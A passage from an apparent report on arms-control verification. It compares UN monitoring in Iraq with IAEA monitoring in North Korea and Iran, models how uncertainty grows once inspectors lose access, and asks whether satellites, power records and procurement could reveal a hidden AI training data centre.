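UNSCOM designed its monitoring on the assumption that, by the time it relied on monitoring alone, Iraq would have disclosed all its prohibited programmes and UNSCOM would have disposed of the weapons. The Amorim panel describes this assumption in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999). The monitoring system therefore did not have to search for hidden weapons, which was the job of separate disarmament teams. The panel called this a "two-track" approach.

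The assumption allowed UNSCOM to be lenient. It had the right to inspect Iraq's permitted missiles anywhere at any time, but it gave this up and checked their tags by appointment. These checks would have missed any missile Iraq had not declared, and as late as January 1999, UNSCOM had not carried out special inspections to verify that Iraq had declared all the missiles it was supposed to.

There were reasons to keep monitoring separate from disarmament. Monitoring was less intrusive, so Iraq could accept it more easily, and a dispute over the search for old weapons did not have to stop it. In 1998, for example, monitoring continued for almost three months after Iraq had blocked disarmament work. But the separation left a gap when Iraq's disclosures were false, because the monitors relied on disarmament work that was incomplete.

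The panel recommended reinforced monitoring. Inspectors would assume, as the IAEA already did, that Iraq had the expertise to misuse any relevant material it had kept or could obtain. They would draw up new baselines from everything they had learned since 1991 and identify the critical steps at which they could detect a revival of the old programmes. They would also inspect military sites regularly and keep investigating those programmes. The panel wanted more inspectors, regional offices, better laboratories and an independent source of long-term funding.

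Reinforced monitoring needed no new legal powers, because Resolution 715 and related resolutions already gave inspectors full access. The panel noted that UNSCOM had never fully used its monitoring plan. But the plan lacked Iraq's consent. The panel admitted that Iraq would find reinforced monitoring more intrusive than before, and that even the best system would be useless if it existed only on paper.

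The Council adopted the idea in Resolution 1284, but Iraq refused to let the inspectors in. They did not arrive until November 2002, and then had less than four months to work while an invasion force assembled nearby. That period was too short and too unusual to show whether reinforced monitoring would have worked over many years.

### Iraq without inspectors, 1999 to 2002

Iraq's missile programme changed quickly once the inspectors left. UNSCOM had imposed two restrictions to stop Iraq from building a longer-range missile out of SA-2 parts. In 1994 it limited the diameter of one missile under development to 600 millimetres, and in 1997 it banned SA-2 parts in missiles for ground targets. Iraq never formally accepted these restrictions but, according to UNMOVIC, it did not produce missiles that broke them until the inspectors left.

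In 2001 Iraq began developing the Al Samoud-2, a missile 760 millimetres in diameter that used an SA-2 engine and guidance parts. By early 2003 Iraq had made 97 of them. It had also started work in 1999 on a solid-fuelled missile, the Al Fatah, and repaired two propellant-casting chambers that UNSCOM had ordered destroyed. Both missiles flew further than 150 kilometres in some tests.

Iraq declared the Al Samoud-2 missile on 7 December 2002, shortly after inspections resumed, and claimed it was legal. UNMOVIC consulted an international panel of experts, ruled in February 2003 that the missile could exceed the range limit, and supervised the destruction of 72 of them before leaving Iraq. Counting the SA-2 engines was harder. The Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq* reports that Iraq first claimed to have imported 131, UNMOVIC found 231, and an Iraqi engineer gave the total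 as 567.

Inspectors found no similar revival in the other programmes. The IAEA told the Council it had seen no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC was less certain about biological weapons. In March 2003 it reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax still existed. Iraq had declared 8,445 litres and said it had destroyed them all in 1991, but the missing growth medium could have produced between 15,000 and 25,000 litres.

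That presumption was probably wrong. By 2006 UNMOVIC had concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991. Comparing imports with declared use helped expose Al Hakam because Iraq's story about the hospitals was absurd. But inspectors could not tell from the comparison whether Iraq had hidden the missing material, destroyed it without records or never turned it into anthrax. UNSCOM trusted Iraq's declarations too much before 1995, and after that the inspectors' distrust led them to suspect weapons that no longer existed.

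### The verdicts compared

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC judged the same monitoring system differently. In January 1999 UNSCOM wrote that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during its first four years, both about the old programmes and about prohibited work that continued "even under the Commission's monitoring". In 2006 UNMOVIC claimed that UN verification had deterred Iraq from resuming prohibited activities. It wrote that Iraq had halted its secret missile projects once monitoring was fully operational, and that it had engaged in "proscribed missile activities" only between 1999 and 2002.

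Part of the disagreement disappears when Iraq's known activities are put in order.

| Activity | Dates | State of missile monitoring | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret SA-2 conversion projects | 1992 to 1993 | Not yet started | Iraq admitted them after Kamel defected |
| Purchase of long-range missile gyroscopes | 1993 to 1995 | Operating from August 1994, without import notifications | Outside information and a seizure in Jordan |
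| Undeclared perchlorate plant | From 1995 | Operating | An inspection of an unlisted site in early 1996 |
| Al Samoud-2 missile | From 2001 | Suspended | Iraq declared it in December 2002 |

Much of what misled UNSCOM dated from before monitoring began. The SA-2 projects, for example, took place while disarmament inspectors were visiting Iraq but before there was any resident team or camera network. They are evidence that the disarmament inspections were weak and the baseline was poor, not that the later monitoring system failed.

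The gyroscopes are harder to reconcile with UNMOVIC's claim. Iraq completed that purchase a year after missile monitoring started, so it did not confine its prohibited missile activities to the years without inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM also found a computer disk with flight simulations for illegal missiles. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Iraq did not produce or deploy prohibited missiles while monitoring was operating, although it kept buying parts.

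Each commission also had reasons for its emphasis. UNSCOM wrote just after Iraq had forced its work to a halt, to explain why it could not certify that Iraq had disarmed. UNMOVIC wrote after the war, when the absence of weapons had made inspection look much more successful, and it was defending an approach it hoped other countries would use. UNSCOM had been more positive in 1996, when it reported to the Council that monitoring "is in place and functions effectively".

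The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country after the invasion with access that no UN inspector had had, including to captured officials and documents. It concluded in its main report, in September 2004, that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Only small numbers of old chemical munitions turned up. UNMOVIC notes that the group agreed with the inspectors that only two Scud missiles were unaccounted for.

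The group was less reassuring about Iraq's intentions, judging that Saddam Hussein wanted to escape sanctions and keep the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes afterwards. It found no written plan for this and relied largely on what officials said they had understood him to want. It also found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, but Iraq had produced none of them.

The group reported one clear failure of UN monitoring. Throughout the period, Iraq's intelligence service had run small undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, mainly for its own operations. These were not factories for military weapons, but they show that a state could hide small-scale work even under some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted.

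### Monitoring, sanctions, bombing and Iraq's own decisions

The years without inspectors after 1998 offer a rough test of what monitoring had contributed. Iraq built missiles that UNSCOM's restrictions had ruled out, which suggests that monitoring had held back the missile programme. But investigators found no revival of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons production, so monitoring was probably not the only thing restraining Iraq.

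The missile evidence suggests that monitoring worked. The Al Samoud-2 broke both of UNSCOM's specific restrictions, and Iraq started it only after the people who enforced them had left. UNMOVIC also reports that Kamel and other senior Iraqis said in interviews that inspections had deterred them. Their testimony deserves some weight, although they had dealt with the system's officials for years, and Kamel could describe only the period before August 1995.

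Some of Iraq's missile progress after 1998 might have happened even with inspectors present, because its engineers had gained several more years of experience with permitted missiles, and oil sales and smuggling were bringing in more money. The resulting missile, though, would probably have stayed closer to the rules.

Sanctions probably explain more of the restraint in the other programmes. They remained in force while the inspectors were away, and a new chemical or biological weapons factory would have destroyed Iraq's case for lifting them. UNMOVIC was cautious about biological weapons, saying that inspections combined with sanctions "may have been a deterrent". The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme around the end of 1995 because discovery would have endangered relief from sanctions. If that is right, sanctions deterred Iraq partly because inspectors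 were likely to discover a violation.

Trade restrictions also limited what Iraq could build, which slowed its missile programme but did not stop it. Iraq still could not make its own gyroscopes, and it never finished a suitable guidance system for the Al Fatah missile. It reportedly gave its army 37 of these missiles without one. But it imported hundreds of SA-2 engines despite the restrictions.

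Bombing destroyed fewer weapons than its scale might suggest. In 1991 it wrecked many missile factories, but Iraq had already moved most of the equipment elsewhere, and the bombing destroyed none of its operational Al Hussein missiles or mobile launchers. Coalition aircraft attacked only one of the five main sites in the biological programme. The strikes of December 1998 also damaged missile facilities, but the missile programme then expanded. The threat of force was more useful, because it helped get inspectors into Iraq. UNMOVIC thought inspections needed military, political and economic pressure to be assured of even limited success.

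In some areas, Iraq itself contributed the most to its disarmament. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed 85 long-range missiles and, by its own account, all its biological weapons. It apparently did this to keep inspectors from finding them, so the disarmament inspections deserve some of the credit even though inspectors did not supervise the destruction. Monitoring deserves none because it did not yet exist. Iraq destroyed the weapons without witnesses and kept few records, which made it almost impossible to prove later that they were gone.

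UN inspectors supervised much of the rest of the destruction. By 1999 UNSCOM had destroyed or verified the destruction of more than 88,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. Standing monitoring then covered a reduced arsenal and a damaged industry, which made it easier than it would have been in a country with intact factories and ready suppliers.

Monitoring in Iraq also never operated without sanctions. If the Council had lifted them, Iraq would have had more money, more imports and less to lose from a minor violation. If the Iraq Survey Group was right about Saddam Hussein's intentions, he would also have tried to rebuild his weapons programs then.

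## What happens when the monitored state withdraws access?

Unlike Iraq, North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 agreed to monitoring in exchange for energy aid or sanctions relief. Both cut it back after the deals broke down. The IAEA knew almost at once that it had lost access, but it has become less certain about each programme ever since.

### The freeze at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon had a small 5-megawatt (electric) reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams, but samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit two sites where they expected to find waste from the extraction. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence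 of the reactor's operating history.

The United States and North Korea ended the crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze the reactor, the extraction plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors it was building. In return, it would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material.

A freeze is fairly easy to monitor, because any activity is a violation. Two or three inspectors at a time lived near the site, and cameras and seals covered the idle buildings between their rounds. American technicians packed the 8,000 rods into canisters, which the inspectors sealed. The rods held roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or at least three of the IAEA's significant quantities. For eight years the inspectors could confirm that North Korea had extracted none of this plutonium, had made no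 new fuel and had not resumed work on the larger reactors. They could not find out how much plutonium it had extracted before 1992, because the agreement put off full inspections until the power reactors were well advanced.

The inspectors also had no right to search the rest of the country. In the late 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and fits inside an ordinary industrial building, so the seals at Yongbyon could not show whether one existed elsewhere. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea about enrichment and reported that its officials had admitted to a programme, which North Korea then denied. In November the United States and its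 partners stopped the oil shipments.

On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. About ten days later its technicians began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Everyone knew about the breach within a day or so, but it was much less clear what North Korea then did with the rods. During 2003 it claimed to have extracted all the plutonium from them. In January 2004 it showed the empty storage pond to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

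### North Korea from above

Inspectors returned in July 2007, after North Korea agreed in talks with five other countries to shut Yongbyon down again. They installed new seals and cameras. In June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The talks then stalled over how inspectors would verify North Korea's account of its programme. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again.

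In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in the fuel factory, which inspectors had monitored until they left in April 2009. His hosts said construction had begun that same month. If that is true, North Korea had probably learned to make centrifuges somewhere else while the inspectors were at Yongbyon. As with the empty pond, outsiders learned of the hall because North Korea chose to show it to a visitor.

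The IAEA has had to rely on satellite images and open sources to monitor North Korea since 2009. These work fairly well for reactors, which give off steam and warm water when they run. KBS World's *IAEA sieht Anzeichen für Weiterbetrieb von Nordkoreas Urananreicherungsanlagen in Yongbyon und Kangson* reports the agency's finding that the small reactor restarted in mid-October 2024 after about 60 days, long enough to change the fuel. In November 2026 the agency thought this reactor was probably still running, in its seventh fuel cycle, and that a newer one had been operating since April, according to 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026). At full power the small reactor makes roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so analysts who know when it ran can estimate how much it has produced.

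Images reveal much less about enrichment. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors on 18 November 2026 that builders had started another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Images can date the construction that precisely, but they cannot show how many centrifuges the extension will hold. Nor can overhead photographs alone confirm the 2025 claim by South Korea's unification minister, reported in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), that North Korea had four enrichment facilities running every day.

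Suppose analysts judge from a hall's floor area that it holds between 1,000 and 2,000 centrifuges. Their highest estimate of each machine's output is twice their lowest, and the machines may run anywhere from half the time to all of it. The highest estimate of the plant's output is then eight times the lowest. An inspector inside could remove most of that uncertainty by counting the machines and sampling the product.

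### Continuous monitoring in Iran

The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, allowed limited uranium enrichment, so inspectors had to measure what working plants produced. Iran could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235. That amount contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb.

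The IAEA monitored each stage of production. It tracked uranium concentrate, the raw material, from the mills onward. It kept cameras and seals on the equipment that made rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so rotor production was a chokepoint. An online enrichment monitor took continuous readings at the Natanz enrichment plant. The agreement also set out a procedure for inspectors to get access to undeclared sites within 24 days, and a procurement channel covered imports. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to hide both uranium and centrifuges from these checks.

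The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of this work and of wider inspections under an agreement called the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. The full system ran from 16 January 2016 to 8 May 2019, when Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, a year after the American withdrawal.

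### Losing access in stages

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 agreement and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops and to undeclared sites. The cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed the equipment installed under the agreement, including 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate. It has concluded that it cannot restore that knowledge.

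Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. During an unannounced inspection of the Fordow plant in January 2023, they found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. By June 2025 inspectors knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges at the declared plants, but they did not know how many others Iran had made.

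On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency it intended to establish another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A year later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was.

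Iran then allowed inspectors to return to some sites. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, and inspectors visited undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran. But UN sanctions returned later that month, and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* recounts. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about its uranium.

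The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, describes a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. The memorandum envisaged diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared it over on 8 July.

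| Subject of monitoring | Last verification or access |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 |
| Uranium concentrate | February 2021 |
| Access to undeclared sites | February 2021 |
| Online measurement of enrichment | June 2022 |
| Uranium stock | 17 May 2025, with estimates to 13 June |
| Centrifuges at the three operating enrichment plants | 27 May to 11 June 2025 |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | October 2026 |

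### What the IAEA could not account for in late 2026

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was gas enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that gas, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operation. Another 8,599.6 kilograms was less enriched gas, and 834.4 kilograms was in other forms.

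The uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran could technically use it in a bomb, but that the device would be large and unwieldy. Iran would more likely enrich it to 90 per cent first, and some of its centrifuges probably survived the attacks.

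The agency's reports became less informative over time. In September 2025 it could still estimate what the uranium stock had been just before the attacks. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, the agency still believed in November 2025 that the uranium was at the Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz sites, though Iran might have moved it within them. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles carried. By June 2026 it could provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or location.

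In its November 2026 report, the agency went further, concluding that it could not rule out diversion of declared nuclear material. Iran had ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) reports that in late November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee announced that bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty were ready if the leadership wanted them.

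### What a withdrawal reveals

Withdrawing access is evidence about a government's plans, but its strength depends on how likely an innocent government would be to do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state intends to build a weapon. The observer also thinks that a state with that intention would have an 80 per cent chance of expelling inspectors, and an innocent state a 20 per cent chance. An expulsion then raises the observer's estimate that the state intends to build a weapon to 50 per cent.

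An attack on the state's nuclear sites weakens that inference, because even an innocent government may fear that inspectors' findings will help the attacker choose new targets. If the probability that an innocent state would refuse access rises to 60 per cent, the same refusal raises the estimate only to 25 per cent. Iran gave a reason of this kind in February 2026, when it told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran may be right about the danger and also be hiding something. The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

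A state can also withdraw access to gain leverage. Iran reduced it after American sanctions, after criticism from the Board and after UN sanctions returned. Each cut may have been a bargaining move that Iran intended to reverse. But even if access is restored, inspectors may not be able to recover the knowledge they lost in the meantime.

### How uncertainty grows

Once inspectors leave, the most a state could have is the last known stock plus everything it could have made since:

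highest possible stock = *S* + *c* × *t*,

where *S* is the last known stock, *c* is the greatest possible monthly output and *t* is the number of months without inspection.

For example, by the IAEA's figures, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by 32.3 kilograms in the 27 days before the attacks, or about 36 kilograms per 30-day month. If the plants had survived and kept up that rate unobserved, the upper limit would have risen as follows.

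| Months without inspection | Highest possible stock at 60 per cent | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 441 kg | 10.6 |
| 1 | 477 kg | 11.4 |
| 3 | 549 kg | 13.2 |
| 6 | 657 kg | 15.8 |
| 12 | 873 kg | 21.0 |
| 17 | 1,053 kg | 25.3 |

Other evidence can reduce this limit. The stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent fell by 90.4 kilograms in the same 27 days, probably because Iran was using it to make the 60 per cent material. At that rate the remaining 184.1 kilograms would have lasted about eight weeks, after which Iran would have had to make more or start from less enriched uranium. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating, so output has probably been far lower than in the table. The lower limit is uncertain too, because the bombs may have destroyed or buried some of the stock.

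Losing track of centrifuge production creates a faster-growing uncertainty. Suppose a workshop secretly makes 50 centrifuges a month, and each one, from the month after its manufacture, adds 20 grams a month to a hidden stock. The hidden stock after *t* months is

50 × 0.02 × *t*(*t* − 1)/2 kilograms.

That comes to 15 kilograms after six months, 66 after a year and 276 after two years. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the stock, because the number of machines keeps growing while the earlier ones keep working. These figures are invented, but they show why losing access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021 mattered, even though inspectors still visited the declared plants almost daily. By June 2025, Iran had been able to make centrifuges that the agency could not count for more than four years.

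An observer's suspicion also grows. In an earlier example, a year of good monitoring with no findings lowered the suspected chance of a covert programme from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. Now suppose that monitoring ends and that, in each later month, there is a 2 per cent chance that a state without a programme starts one. The suspicion after *t* months is

1 − 0.976 × 0.98ᵗ.

It reaches about 13 per cent after six months. After about ten months it is back at 20 per cent, and the benefit of the year of monitoring has gone. After a year it reaches about 23 per cent.

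If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium they find, but their count would need to be nearly complete. One significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, less than a tenth of the stock. Even if inspectors found 390 kilograms, the missing 51 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, though it might only be buried under a collapsed tunnel. Centrifuges would be harder to account for than uranium, because the agency has no reliable production total to compare with the machines Iran presents.

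### South Africa's records

Inspectors can sometimes reconstruct a history they did not observe, as they did in South Africa. The country built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. The enrichment plant that supplied it had operated for more than a decade without international inspection, so the IAEA had no continuity of knowledge.

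South Africa's government gave inspectors the plant's operating records, let them interview former staff and invited them to visit any site they wanted. The inspectors used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant had made and compared that estimate with what the country still held. The comparison was not exact, and officials had destroyed many of the weapon design documents. But the agency found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

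South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons by choice and benefited from being believed, so it had a reason to help inspectors resolve discrepancies. Iran and North Korea have bargained over access or refused it. South Africa's uranium was also in storage, whereas some of Iran's may be under rubble, so even a fully cooperative Iranian government might not be able to account for its uranium as well as South Africa did.

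### Warning and response

Monitoring of the Yongbyon freeze succeeded in giving warning. The IAEA reported the broken seals almost immediately, and North Korea still needed months to extract the plutonium and almost four years to test a bomb. Hidden work under a false declaration might have given other governments no warning. The freeze also kept the reactor idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger ones.

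Governments did not use the warning to stop North Korea. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council passed no resolution about its weapons programmes until July 2006. Detection took a few days, but the response took longer than North Korea needed, so better cameras would not have helped.

The United States abandoned the exchange because North Korea appeared to be cheating through enrichment, and continued oil shipments would have rewarded the cheating. But North Korea's first bomb used plutonium, and the country did not show anyone a working enrichment plant until 2010. This order of events suggests that the plutonium freeze was worth more in 2002 than the agreement's critics thought, even though it did nothing to stop enrichment.

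The break in Iran was also visible, but it came in stages, and no single stage forced other governments to decide what to do. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but put off reporting it to the Security Council, then put it off again that September, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. In the earlier Iranian case, the Board found a breach in September 2005 and decided to report it in February 2006, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The Council adopted its first resolution that July. A similar result is less likely now because Russia and China voted against the 2026 referral and can veto new penalties, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.

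Other countries did respond to Iran. European governments restored UN sanctions, and Israel and the United States bombed the plants. The bombing probably set back enrichment, but it also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Whether the bombing left Iran further from a bomb depends on how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived, and the IAEA cannot establish either without access.

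An agreement's limits still matter after monitoring ends, because they determine what a state has when inspectors leave. Under the 2015 limits, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, so if it had expelled the inspectors in 2016, other governments would have had months to respond. By June 2025, American estimates of the time Iran would need had fallen to a week or two.

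## Could a hidden data centre be found?

Researchers have begun to draft agreements that would limit AI development much as arms-control treaties limit weapons. Many of the drafts regulate the training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Developers carry out training runs in data centres, on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. They measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling for a single run, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A state could secretly exceed such a ceiling at a site it had never declared. Monitors would then have to find one or more buildings with enough AI chips for a prohibited run.

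### The size of the target

Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, is a common unit for comparing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW) of power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW, since the chips themselves draw 70 MW and servers and network equipment roughly double that.

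If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum, then 100,000 chips complete 4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table extends this calculation to smaller sites, assuming each chip uses 1.3 kilowatts, and lists the cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten would expect to see outside.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Cooling equipment |
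|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 9½ months | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 79 years | 9½ months | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A patient violator can therefore use a smaller site. With 10,000 chips, it would need less than a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and its site would use a tenth of the power. The ceiling matters even more, because under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP monitors would have to find sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, which look much like other commercial buildings from outside.

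### Electricity

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI systems far more capable than people, wrote this draft treaty. According to the draft, even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. But a line to a smelter looks much like a line to a data centre, so analysts would need other evidence to tell which one it supplies.

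Utility records could help find a hidden data centre, because a large group of AI chips can draw nearly the same power around the clock, while most offices and shops use less at night. But other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A site with about 100 chips would draw only 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power.

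The monitored state may also refuse to share its records, or generate the power itself. Iraq hid the power supply to its calutron plant by burying the cable. A site with 5,000 H100s would be easier to supply discreetly because it needs about 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart compare that to the consumption of 5,500 American homes.

### Heat and cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as especially promising because this heat is hard to mask, but notes that an operator could discharge it into a large body of water. Factories and power stations give off heat too, so a warm building would need closer study before it could be identified as a data centre.

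The cooling equipment can be more distinctive than the heat. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building are unusual. A site with 1,000 chips does not need towers, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

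Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, tested how well a computer program could recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. This is one of the few measurements in the field, but nobody had tried to hide the sites, and the sample included too few small ones to establish exactly where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their own threshold of about 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

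A building correctly identified as a data centre may still be legitimate. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. A search of images would therefore produce a long list of legitimate data centres, and inspectors would have to enter them, or obtain other evidence, to find out which held AI chips.

### Construction and the time available

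Builders of a large data centre have to clear land, put up halls and install cooling and electrical equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has used satellite images and public documents to catalogue 96 AI data centres whose computers can together draw 15.1 gigawatts. Its page on one of them, *Google Omaha*, estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and can supply its computers with 237 megawatts. The estimate draws on images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data about chips.

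Such catalogues are far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, estimated that its public data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of existing systems. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. Most of the companies behind these gaps had no reason to hide, whereas a covert builder would not file honest permits. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists therefore values images as an independent check on permits and company announcements.

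The long construction period gives monitors their best opportunity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years for a larger one that Meta is building. A 130 MW site should take less time. Suppose it takes 18 months, and analysts have a 10 per cent chance each month of recognising the site as a data centre. They would then have an 85 per cent chance of finding it before the 29-day run begins, but only about a 10 per cent chance during the run.

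Other governments also need time to act before the run ends, because after that the violator can copy the finished model onto ordinary storage devices. If they need four months, analysts have to find the site within the first 15 of the 19 months, and the chance of finding it in time falls to 79 per cent. A violator that fitted out an existing building in three months would finish the project in four, leaving other governments no time to respond even if analysts recognised the site on the first day.

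### Equipment, staff and informants

Besides chips, a covert data centre needs networking, power and cooling equipment, and buying it leaves records. Teague and colleagues describe a standard design in which 8,192 AI chips need 292 large network switches, plus the cables and optical parts that connect them. The site would also need transformers, backup generators and chillers. Ordinary data centres buy the same things, so these records are most useful for checking a site that already looks suspicious. A company that ordered hundreds of large network switches but had no known data centre would be worth visiting.

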